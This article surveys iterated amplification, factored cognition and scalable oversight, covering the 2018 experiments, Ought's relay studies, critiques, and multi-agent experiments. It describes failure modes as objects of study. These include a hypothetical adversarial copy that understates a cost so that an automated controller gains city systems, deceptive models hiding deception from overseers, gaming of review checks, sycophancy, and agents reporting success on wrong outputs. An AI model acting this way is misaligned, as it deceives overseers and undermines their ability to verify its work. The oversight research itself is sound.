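# When iterated amplification and task decomposition stop giving reliable oversight

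## How iterated amplification and task decomposition are meant to work

Iterated amplification, which many writers call iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a method for training AI systems on tasks that no person can carry out, or even judge, without help. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. A new model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the new model as the helper. The splitting step, task decomposition, is older than the method, and other proposals for supervising AI use it too. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) groups these proposals under amplified or scalable oversight, meaning the use of AI to extend human judgement.

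Such help is needed because machine learning requires a training signal that indicates which outputs to make more likely. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can supply it for a game of Go by checking who won, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. For tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, one person can neither demonstrate good work nor take in enough of the situation to grade anybody else's. Some of these tasks have results that can eventually be measured, such as economic growth, but a model that has to wait ten years for each data point will not learn much.

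When developers cannot measure what they want, in practice they train on a proxy. For example, a company that cannot measure whether its product benefits society can train on whether users report being satisfied. Reported satisfaction stops being a good measure of that benefit if training optimises it hard enough, since an agent may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. Iterated amplification tries to avoid the proxy by building the training signal for a large task from judgements small enough for a person to make well.

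### From a question to a trained model

Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a human overseer, H, who has to say which of two designs for a city's public transit system is better. X is the current model.

1. H reads the question and thinks of a subquestion that would help, for instance which design would be more useful to residents. A copy of X answers it. H sees the answer and asks another (which design costs more in total?) and another (what could go wrong with each?), up to a fixed number.
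2. H weighs the answers and writes a verdict. The whole arrangement of a person plus several copies of the model is Amplify(X), and this is the amplification step.
3. The question and the verdict become a training example. X learns to produce the verdict straight from the question, with no subquestions in between. This is distillation.
4. The improved X takes over as helper, and H starts on the next question.

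Each subquestion could be split further. Estimating the total cost splits into estimating construction, maintenance and non-financial costs such as disruption to the streets. Estimating the construction cost then splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs from them. But each round splits a question by only one level. H asks about construction costs, and X answers using what it learned in earlier rounds.

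At the start, X is untrained and answers at random. Its answers to H's subquestions are useless, so H can answer only the questions that need no help, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's help with easy questions to answer slightly harder ones, which X learns next. At every point, H working with copies of X does modestly better than X alone, and X is trained to match that improving performance. The margin can be small. If ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one, X still has something to learn from, and the copies need not run at the same time.

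Two techniques reduce the human's work. First, a second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, then generates most of the training data, since asking a person for every example would take too much human time. Second, H does not have to read all the material a question depends on. Given a hundred-page design document, H can ask questions that each depend on a smaller part of it, continuing until the remaining questions depend only on isolated facts.

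The most similar well-known system is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. It searches through possible moves to improve on its initial choice, and a neural network learns to reproduce the result of the search. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an explainer on the method, stresses that the search in AlphaGo Zero is a fixed algorithm, whereas people direct the amplification in IDA. Go also has a score, but only H's own judgement defines a better transit system. H's views on how much delay is worth how much money, or which risks a city should accept, enter the process only when H combines the subanswers, and X has to learn those values along with the skill.

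The finished model keeps none of the tree of subquestions. Christiano and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because treating a problem as a whole is often far more efficient than solving its pieces separately, and X can learn such shortcuts. The drawback is that X may reach an answer by a different method from the one H approved, because the procedure checks only that the two methods give the same answers on the training questions.

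### HCH and two related schemes

If the cycle ran forever and every distillation were perfect, X would eventually stop changing and would answer each question exactly as H would with X's help. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes this end point as the fixed point of the amplification operator. Christiano calls it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Reaching it would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time, so it serves only as a theoretical ideal. It is useful because it separates whether a vast tree of careful people would answer a question correctly from whether training can produce a model that imitates the tree. If the tree would get the question wrong, better training won't correct a model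 that learns to imitate it.

Whether such a tree would answer hard questions correctly depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that many workers who each see a small part of a problem can together do thinking that seems to require a single mind. Hubinger questions whether this includes intuitive flashes of insight. If trees of people cannot reproduce those, HCH will fail at important tasks that need them.

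In recursive reward modelling, people use models trained on easier evaluation tasks to help them evaluate harder ones, and their judgements provide the reward for training the next model. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the judge as assessing the arguments rather than the underlying task. Debate is recursive, like amplification, but a debater answers subquestions while defending a position, whereas amplification gives each subquestion to an independent copy of the model that has no position to defend.

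### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five small algorithmic tasks. A hand-coded program, rather than a human, split the questions and combined the answers. X, the model being trained, was a modest Transformer, the type of neural network that underlies today's language models. The "primitive" questions at the bottom of each tree, such as whether two points in a network are neighbours, always received the correct answer automatically.

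| Task | Question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item land after k rounds of the same shuffle? | Do half the rounds, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined through others? | Look up the definition, then evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
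| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fix the first open digit as 0, then as 1, and add | 10,000 |

To find where an item lands after 13 shuffles, for example, the program splits the problem into two sub-questions, where the item lands after 6 shuffles and where it lands from there after 6 more, and then looks up the last shuffle. Splitting every sub-question this way until only single shuffles remain takes 13 look-ups, while the trained model gives the answer in one step.

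For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model on correct answers, which took tens of millions of labelled examples. Amplification reached similar performance with the 6,000 to 24,000 calls in the table, somewhat more training steps and about twice the computation per question. It reduces how much an expert would have to supply, but X still needed an enormous number of examples, which the loop generated. Accuracy was a little lower on questions that needed more levels of splitting. The main positive finding is that the loop worked at all. X was learning from a teacher built out of X, with no outside check on the answers, so training could easily have cycled without making progress.

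Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments left much untested. The experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or on whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that people would produce. The tasks all had known answers, which made results easy to score, but the method is meant for a different class of problem. The range of training questions already covered every subquestion the program would ask, which a designer would have to arrange by hand in a realistic setting. X also learned by imitation, while the researchers suspected that many important applications would derive a reward from Amplify(X) and train X to maximise it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, described the idea as "in its very early stages" and explained that using an actual human would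 have introduced complications.

### What has to hold

The 2018 set-up guaranteed by construction several things that a real application would have to earn. Five of them carry the scheme.

- The task divides. *Progress and preservation in IDA*, an online essay on ways the method could fail, gives this condition a fairly exact form. No subquestion may be harder than the original, at least one must be easier, and the chain must end in questions that a person can answer directly. Finding the split and combining the results must also take less effort than answering outright. OpenAI illustrated the requirement with network security: a person can break "defend a collection of servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact. The same person can also do a very small piece of the job, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks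 suspicious.
- The copies answer their parts reliably. A hand-coded look-up never errs. A language model asked to forecast ridership will.
- Combining preserves correctness. The assembled answer has to be as good as a correct direct answer, within some tolerance, and the essay points out that meeting the tolerance at each step is not enough, because small shifts in meaning can add up over a long series of steps. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, build a proposal on an openly stated version of this assumption. They would train a highly capable model to split tasks into parts that people can still guide, and their "part-to-complete generalization hypothesis" is that if the solutions to the parts respect human values, the complete solution will too.
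- Distillation preserves behaviour. X has to match the amplified system on questions that nobody asked during training, by whatever internal route it has found. The model that stands in for H has to split and combine as H would, even as the subanswers it sees keep changing.
- No component subverts the process. Christiano and colleagues argued that running a team of copies is easier than running a team of people, partly because the copies are "trained exclusively to solve the problem they are given" and so bring no office politics. Training a model for a purpose does not guarantee that the model adopts the purpose, so this is the assumption with the least behind it.

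Better training can help with distillation, but not with a question that can't be broken into parts, because HCH would fail on that question too. Eight years after the original experiments, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* still lists as open questions which tasks can be usefully decomposed and how to preserve the aim of oversight for those that can.

### Oversight with AI help in 2025 and 2026

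Laboratories already use simpler methods related to the idea. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes a model at OpenAI that reviews every internal pull request, or proposed change to the company's code. Developers reacted positively to its comments more than 80 per cent of the time, though this doesn't show that the comments were correct. Trębacz identifies new risks that developers may rely too heavily on the reviewer and that models may game the checks. The reviewer and the code generator are also part of the same Codex model. An OpenAI job description, *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, lists monitoring Codex's actions as another oversight system now in use.

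Google's position is harder to determine from outside. PC Gamer's *The AI era is no longer a distant promise* quotes a company report that lists "using AI assistance to help maintain oversight" among the measures under consideration. A sceptical reader, commenting in *On Google's Safety Plan*, summarised the plan as "just do the standard thing plus amplified oversight". Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports on using language models to do research on scalable oversight itself.

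In these accounts a model helps people check work, or helps them study how to check it. None describes the recursive tree of 2018, so everyday success with code review is weak evidence about what happens many levels down such a tree. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, does not seem to think the problem is solved. According to Patel's summary of his view in *Paul Christiano* (2026), better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

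### Telling the sources of failure apart

Suppose an amplified system recommends the worse of the two transit designs. The remedy depends on the cause, which the recommendation alone does not reveal. To help identify the cause, we can imagine replacing every component with one that is equally capable and sincerely tries to answer its question correctly, then ask whether the system would still recommend the worse design. The replacements must be equally capable because a more capable one might fix a fault that had nothing to do with motives, and a less capable one might add a fault of its own.

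If the failure remains, it is an ordinary limitation. Suppose one copy estimated construction costs and another forecast ridership, and both did so well. The cheaper design costs less because it omits an interchange, but the ridership forecast assumed the interchange would be built. Nobody asked whether the two answers assumed the same design, so H combined two sound subanswers into a bad verdict. Honest components cannot fix this unless somebody thinks to ask that question.

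A failure that disappears in the swap can arise without any intent to deceive. Suppose training rewarded each copy according to how convincing H found its answers. A single precise ridership figure is more convincing than an honest range, so this optimisation pressure made precise figures more common whether or not the evidence supported them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes how, once an AI is more capable than its human rater, unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good, including misleading information and sycophancy. The kind of imitation used in 2018 creates much less of this pressure, because X gets credit for matching the verdict and not for persuading H, but training X to maximise a reward brings the pressure back.

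The remaining possibility is an adversarial component, a copy that pursues some end of its own. Suppose one copy comes out of training preferring AI control over city systems. It answers nearly everything well but understates the maintenance cost of the one design that would hand the signalling to an automated controller. The reward used to train it may have been sound. Hubinger similarly distinguishes outer alignment, which is whether people would like a model that really pursued its training objective, from inner alignment, which is whether training produces a model that pursues it. He adds that a deceptive model may try to hide the deception from its overseer, which neither a missing question nor a badly chosen reward can do.

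Nobody can swap sincere models into a working system, because that would require models already known to be sincere. Mathematical models and experiments with cooperative human workers can serve as substitutes for this test. The causes of failure can also combine. For example, a gap in a decomposition that does little harm when all the copies are sincere gives an adversarial copy a place to insert an error. Diagnosing a mixed case requires finding the minimum conditions that produce the failure. If it can occur with sincere components alone, proving that every model is honest will not prevent it.

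## Tasks that resist being divided into small parts

Ought, a non-profit, spent several years testing the factored cognition hypothesis. Its project page, *Factored Cognition*, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. That is enough time to look up facts and weigh some considerations, but not to learn what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken, if you have never studied that part of physics. Now you can also give up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who are as capable and motivated as you are. Each copy gets 15 minutes too, but runs so fast that you receive its answer immediately. Each copy also has 100 copies of its own, and so on.

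Two levels of helpers work about 2,500 hours in total, and three levels about 250,000. A physics student might be ready for the question about supersymmetry after a few thousand hours of study, so the tree of helpers has enough time. But no helper remembers anything for longer than 15 minutes, and helpers can pass on what they understand only in writing. The hypothesis is that the tree can still solve most important problems despite this handicap.

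### When a piece of a task is a subproblem

Dividing a task into parts is useful only if someone can specify each part, solve it and check the answer without knowing the rest of the task.

Suppose a city wants to know which of its 500 supplier contracts let the supplier raise prices without notice. The overseer sends out the same question 500 times, each time with a different contract. A helper with 15 minutes can find the relevant clause or establish that there isn't one. Another helper can check a positive answer by reading the clause, and a negative one by going through the contract again. The answer for one contract doesn't depend on the others, and the overseer can combine the answers by listing them.

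The answers here are also short, which matters because a task divides better when less information has to pass between its parts. A company that needs 900,000 lines of software can give 300,000 to each of three teams. If each team needs only a page or two about how its part connects to the others, the whole job is about as hard as three separate projects. But the split saves very little work if a team has to understand the other 600,000 lines before it can write its own.

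A hard textbook exercise is more difficult to divide. One standard exercise in abstract algebra is to prove that every group with 15 elements is cyclic. A group is a set with an operation that behaves somewhat like addition, and it is cyclic if repeatedly combining one element with itself produces all the others. Somebody who knows the subject will think of Sylow's theorems, which restrict how many subgroups of certain sizes a group can contain. The number of five-element subgroups must divide 3 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so it is 1. The number of three-element subgroups must divide 5 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so it is also 1. These two subgroups share only the identity and contain 7 elements between them. Each of the other 8 elements must generate the whole group, so the group is cyclic.

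Once somebody has this proof, it is easy to divide into small parts. A helper who has never heard of a group can work out in seconds which divisors of 3 leave a remainder of 1 on division by 5. But no helper in the tree would think to ask that question, because asking it requires knowing that Sylow's theorems apply and that counting subgroups will lead to the proof. A student who solves the exercise has usually spent weeks on easier ones, learning which tools fit which problems. The helpers could instead divide up the textbook, with one person summarising each page, and then try combinations of the book's results. But if the book has proved 200 results by that point and the exercise needs three, there are more than a million combinations, and the helpers lack the understanding to judge which look promising.

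When Ought set out its plans in 2018, it described this sort of problem as especially challenging. It suggested that helpers could build an explicit record of what every term and statement in the book means, detailed enough for later helpers to ask whether one statement implies another, but acknowledged that it was not clear how to do this. Ought was less worried about the amount of work, because in the end a trained model would imitate the full tree's answers without anyone running it. Experts might also be unable to write out their intuition at all.

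Dividing a known solution into parts is much easier than dividing the search for one. Finished work is therefore a risky guide to how well a task divides, because a finished proof or program nearly always looks as though it was produced in steps.

### Ought's experiments with people

Between September and November 2018, Ought had 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Each player spent ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to somebody who had not seen the earlier work. Ought expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers worked for 48 hours in total, started 40 problems and solved four.

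One player remembered opening a ten-page document that recorded everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. Sometimes reading took up a player's whole ten minutes. The work went better when the previous player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players and still failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody had enough time to find.

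Solving only four of 40 problems is weaker evidence against factored cognition than it seems. The players spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, 48 hours in total, which is roughly what one person working alone would have needed. A method that wasted half its time would therefore also have left many problems unfinished. Ought did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and most players tried only a few problems, so they had little practice at handing work over. The relay was also a chain in which every player could read the original problem, whereas the lower helpers in an amplification tree see only a subquestion. At least one researcher sympathetic to amplification had predicted beforehand that ten-minute players would probably never finish a hard problem of this kind, so both sides expected the failure and it can't do much to settle their disagreement.

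Ought then moved from producing answers to judging them, which is closer to an overseer's job. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell whether its conclusion was true. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert picked quotations that counted against each step. Judges who had not read the review rated how likely a single claim or subclaim was to be true, given the evidence they were shown. At least four judges rated each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

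The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With settings that kept wrong acceptances rare, the judges classified 65 per cent of claims correctly with one-level arguments and 69 per cent with two-level arguments. With the two-level arguments, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones.

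But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and separately for each depth. Under another reasonable setting, the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. The results do not show that two levels work better than one, which is the comparison amplification depends on. The conditions were also rather favourable, because the expert who chose each claim also built the argument for it and had instructions to pick claims that suited a two-level argument.

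In eight of the nine wrong acceptances, judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was fairly clear from various remarks in the review, including that one of them was a college graduate, but not from any short quotation. A judge who sees one step can notice bad evidence, but has to know the whole text to notice that evidence is missing.

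The same thing happened with true claims. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and a few short quotations will not convey the effect. These cases are clearer evidence of an ordinary limitation, because everyone involved was trying to get the right answer. When the expert was deliberately defending a false claim, some of the errors may have occurred only because the expert was a skilled advocate.

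### The case that people factor problems badly

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks Ought was right to test the idea, but that anybody who had watched a real company at work could have predicted how the relay would go. In a 2022 piece that he labelled as deliberately one-sided, he argued that ordinary companies show every day how badly people divide up thinking. When a business owner wants a contract, the owner knows the business and the lawyer knows contract law. Even when both are honest and want a good contract, Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to produce a much better one. He describes the same pattern in product design, where a designer who can also write code does far better than a designer working with an engineer. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and no general solution exists.

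Wentworth calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy. Its defenders reply that real bureaucrats play politics, whereas the members of HCH would all be trying to help, but Wentworth answers that most real bureaucrats are trying to help too. A helper far down the tree might ignore the assigned question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is compelling, each helper above passes it on. A very large tree produces many such messages, and even if nobody intends it, the ones that reach the top are those people are most inclined to pass on, whether or not they are true.

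Wentworth agrees that some problems, such as assembly-line production, divide well, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that involves the real world. But an overseer who relies on decomposition has to divide the task, then each of its parts, and so on. Wentworth argues that a single subproblem that people cannot factor is enough to spoil the result.

A subtask that can't be divided does no harm if one helper can finish it within the time limit. If it is too large for one helper and the final answer depends on it, the whole task fails, as a proof fails when one of its lemmas is unproved. By contrast, an estimate that averages twenty comparable projects can still be usable with one bad entry. An overseer who can't judge the task as a whole may not know which case applies.

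One person who replied to Wentworth pointed out that organisations achieve things that individuals cannot, and that start-ups which sell for more tend to have more employees. Wentworth answered that 100 people get more done in a month partly because they work 100 times as many hours, and that valuable companies can afford to hire. Instagram, as he recalled, had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. A better answer is that employees spend months or years building a shared understanding of the work, which factored cognition rules out. An engineer in the same discussion described ten-person design teams in which everybody constantly explained things to everybody else, because the best fix for a problem with a laser was sometimes a change to an algorithm. He thought such a project would collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it. So although the success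 of companies is good evidence that teams can do more than individuals, it is poor evidence that helpers who each work for 15 minutes can.

Another reply was that dividing a task only has to help a little, because amplification can build on a small improvement at each round. But every round must bring some improvement on the questions that matter. If the helpers add nothing on a particular kind of question, repeating the process adds nothing either. The film-review experiment is compatible with a small gain from the second level or with none.

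The parts don't all have to be independent. In amplification, the overseer can read one answer before asking the next question, so the steps can be sequential. For example, a programmer adding features to a user interface can often improve on the previous person's code without knowing much of its history. Working sequentially makes more tasks divisible, but everything that later steps need must fit into what one helper passes to the next. The relay players could work sequentially, and many spent their ten minutes reading notes.

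Economic theory gives some reason to think that identical goals would remove most of the friction, because its standard explanations of inefficient firms depend on people having different interests. But one participant described a shared house early in the pandemic whose members trusted each other to be honest, yet spent hours each week negotiating rules about visits and takeaway food. They ended the negotiations by charging themselves a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Despite their goodwill, they had found it hard to work out what each activity was worth to somebody else.

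Wentworth was most convinced by the reply that AI systems can be copied. A company has to teach its way of working to every new employee, while developers can teach a complex procedure to one model and then run as many copies as they like. Because the teaching effort does not grow with the number of workers, AI systems could use far more sophisticated ways of dividing work than any company does. Wentworth accepted the point but added that somebody should test it if so much depends on it.

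### Splitting work among language-model agents

In an early large test of task decomposition, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 in 2021 to summarise novels by summarising short sections, then summarising the summaries. The method handled books far longer than the model could read at once, but the results often resembled lists of events, and could easily omit a theme that ran through a whole book without appearing plainly in any one section. Current models can read an entire novel at once, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

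More recent work uses agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets. The teams differed in whether they had a coordinator and whether their members could communicate with each other.

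| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so the best teams raised success on financial analysis from 35 to 63 per cent. In that task, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and a coordinator combined the findings. The Minecraft tasks involve crafting objects from materials, and each action changes what is possible next. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research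 the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the crafting job was necessary.

The equal budgets overstate the losses for amplification. Teams spent much of their budget on messages, and Kim and colleagues attribute part of the loss to this. An overseer who wants answers that people can check might gladly accept a budget several times larger. The difference between financial analysis and Minecraft is harder to dismiss, because both tasks had the same budget rule and scored almost the same on the researchers' measure of complexity. They differed in how much each step depended on earlier ones.

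*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this dependence precisely. It represents each step of a finished job as a dot, with an arrow to every later step that needs it. A bridge is an arrow whose removal splits the drawing in two. Different agents can take the parts on either side of a bridge, and they need to pass along only what the bridge carries. If the steps are so interdependent that there are no bridges, the job can't be divided this way.

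The pattern held with newer models. On command-line tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 77 per cent working alone, while three general-purpose methods for splitting the work solved between 67 and 72 per cent. On everyday assistant tasks it scored 54 alone, and two of the three methods raised that to 60 and 66. Yuan and colleagues built a method that splits the work only at likely bridges, which scored 76 per cent on the command-line tasks and 72 on the everyday ones. As in the textbook exercise, the method has to predict where the bridges will be, because the full drawing exists only once the job is over. Adding more agents or further levels of delegation did not reliably help, which is discouraging for a scheme that is meant to gain from depth.

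Splitting a task lets each agent start with a clear context, which is useful apart from any benefit to oversight because models tend to make more mistakes as the material in front of them grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this benefit against what gets lost when one agent summarises its work for the next. In their running example, an agent reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. It fails about 1 per cent of the time at the start, 5 per cent by the twenty-second transaction and 19 per cent by the hundredth, while each handover brings a loss of about 2 per cent. Splitting is therefore better only for longer ledgers. From measurements of a real model on such a task, they predicted that splitting would start to do better at ten transactions. It did better at 20, 50 and 100, the only lengths they tested.

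A ledger has obvious points at which to divide it, but for other tasks much depends on who makes the division, and some that look indivisible may only need a more skilled person or model to divide them. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which an expert's decomposition raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task that automated splitting methods also failed. Models do not yet seem to be good at this by default. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and a smaller Qwen model delegated only sporadically when working through long documents. Sometimes they tried to read a document that exceeded their limit, and sometimes they passed the original question to a helper unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not fix this at a modest budget, so the researchers trained a model on examples of a splitting strategy.

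### Fewer silent errors, but less checking

Dividing the work can also change the kind of failure an overseer sees. *SheetMind* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5-mini on 221 spreadsheet tasks, with and without a manager agent that split each instruction into steps. Another agent reviewed each action in both cases. Without the manager, the system reported success but returned a wrong file on 35 per cent of tasks. With the manager, this fell to 24 per cent, but the share of correct files also slipped, from about 60 to 58 per cent. Most of the silent errors that disappeared had become visible ones, such as a step that never finished.

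This helps oversight, because a person can deal with a task that has visibly failed but may never notice a plausible wrong number. But the manager only helped with formulas, and it made results worse on pivot tables, which the software could already produce in a single operation. The available operations also mattered far more than the division of labour. When Chen and colleagues replaced about thirty high-level operations with eight basic ones, the agent solved none of the tasks by its own efforts.

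The reviewing agent also had to judge each small step by what that step was meant to do. An earlier version checked after each action whether the whole subtask was complete, and it rejected 76 per cent of the actions it judged, mostly because later steps were still to come. When the researchers had it check instead whether the action had achieved its own purpose, rejections fell to 4 per cent.

Judging each piece by its own purpose can leave nobody judging the assembled result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found this problem in teams of Claude models. Each team had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient.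 It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to favour. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single copy of the same model.

All the agents were cooperative, and none had a hidden goal. But the teams ran the assembled program on real data less often than a single agent did. They were also less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did. Some agents treated it as somebody else's responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in social psychology that people are slower to help in an emergency when others are present. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task. On a second task, a news recommender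 that was supposed to avoid misinformation, these behaviours explained the gap less well, and explained it consistently for only one of the five models.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions mentioned safety. A group chat helped in some cases. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and authorized to change any part of it. This remedy fits poorly with factored cognition because it requires one agent to consider the whole system. It works for a sepsis program because it is easy to run the assembled program and count the missed patients. A plan for a city's transit system has no such test, and if one agent could reliably judge the whole plan, the overseer would have had little reason to divide the question.

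### What more capable models change

All of these failures can happen without an adversary. The relay players wanted to solve their puzzles, and nobody had trained the coding agents to mislead a manager about sepsis. If every worker were replaced with an equally capable and fully sincere one, the tasks would still be hard to divide. The missing checks might not return either, since an agent that stays within its assigned module is following instructions in good faith.

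More capable models help with part of the problem. They can do larger tasks without splitting them, and with suitable training they may find divisions that people and current models miss. A part that is too large for a helper who has only 15 minutes may be manageable for a model that already knows the subject and can fit a whole textbook in its context.

The evidence on errors is less encouraging. On the sepsis task, the gap between teams and single agents was largest for Mythos Preview, the most capable model that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, and small for the two weakest. On the news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so there is no clear trend with capability. In the spreadsheet experiment, wrong values made up 24 per cent of GPT-3.5's failures and 34 per cent of GPT-5's. GPT-5 failed less often overall because it had far fewer visible breakdowns, but each model produced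 wrong values on about 30 tasks.

As models become more capable, developers also have less reason to split work into parts. Kim and colleagues found that additional agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of a set of tasks. Many of today's models are well past that point on tasks that were hard in 2025, so a developer who only wants the work done will increasingly give it to one agent. But human overseers have not become any better at judging that agent's work as a whole, and they need small pieces as much as before. Insisting on a decomposition that people can follow therefore sacrifices more performance as models improve, and the loss is greatest on the tangled tasks where a single agent has the largest advantage.

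## How errors accumulate across subcalls, and when voting removes them

Even a task that divides cleanly can produce a wrong answer, because a large tree needs many correct subanswers. Suppose an answer depends on n subanswers, each wrong independently with probability ε. All n are right with probability (1 − ε)^n. The chance of at least one error is roughly nε while nε is small, but as n grows further, the probability that every subanswer is right falls exponentially.

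Amplification makes n large very quickly. If every question splits into three and the splitting goes five levels deep, the tree has 3^5 = 243 leaf questions. If a component answers each leaf correctly 99 per cent of the time, and any wrong leaf makes the root answer wrong, the root is right with probability 0.99^243, or about 9 per cent. This assumes no mistakes in the 121 steps that split questions and combine answers. If those steps also fail 1 per cent of the time, the probability drops to about 3 per cent.

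If three copies answer each leaf independently and the majority answer is used, a leaf is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong. This has probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, or about 0.03 per cent. All 243 leaves are then right about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when one copy answers each leaf, but the method takes three times the work.

The vote has to happen low in the tree. If the overseer runs three complete trees and compares their final answers, each tree is right only 9 per cent of the time, so at least two of the three are right only about 2 per cent of the time. Voting makes the more likely result even more likely, so it helps only where each copy is usually right. If each copy gets a question wrong 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65 per cent of the time.

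An average error rate can hide errors that all copies share. Suppose the copies always get the same two leaves wrong and the other 241 right. Their average error rate is below 1 per cent, yet the root is always wrong, and voting cannot fix it because every copy makes the same mistakes. The example assumes that any wrong leaf makes the root wrong, whereas some ways of combining answers tolerate a few wrong parts. Errors can compound even when no component misleads anyone, and whether this matters depends on how ε compares with the number of answers the task needs.

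### How errors moved up the levels in the 2018 runs

The 2018 amplification experiments show the same effect one level at a time. Christiano and colleagues tracked the accuracy of the model X and the amplified system separately at each depth of the shuffling task. An answer about 32 shuffles needs two correct answers about 16 shuffles, so the amplified system at depth d + 1 was slightly less accurate than X at depth d. X was less accurate than the amplified system because it was learning to imitate that system. Each level therefore added two small losses of accuracy, one from combining answers and one from distillation.

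The losses stayed small partly because X kept practising easier questions. Training moved on to larger problems once X could predict 85 per cent of the answers in its training data. At that accuracy, two answers would both be right only 72 per cent of the time, so the scheme depended on X continuing to improve on small problems after starting on large ones. Some decompositions also contained checks. In the shortest-path task, the program obtained two candidates for the first step of a route, rejected any that was not next to the starting point, and used X's distance estimates to choose if both passed. It could return a question mark instead of a guess when the answers it received were inconsistent.

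In these runs, the program that stood in for the human never made a mistake. A researcher whom Christiano funded and advised later changed the code so that the overseer sometimes failed, to test whether amplification and distillation raise or lower the failure rate. He trained a very small model on easy tasks and got one encouraging result, in which X became more reliable than the amplified system teaching it. Both this result and the 2018 finding that X always trailed its teacher can hold if the kind of error matters. A model can learn mistakes that follow a pattern, but it can't easily reproduce random ones and will tend to learn the more common, correct answer instead. By the researcher's account, most of his other results either confirmed what he already knew about the code or were useless because of errors in the set-up. He left the field in 2020, before running the planned experiments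 with reinforcement learning, so this result is not a reliable guide to larger systems.

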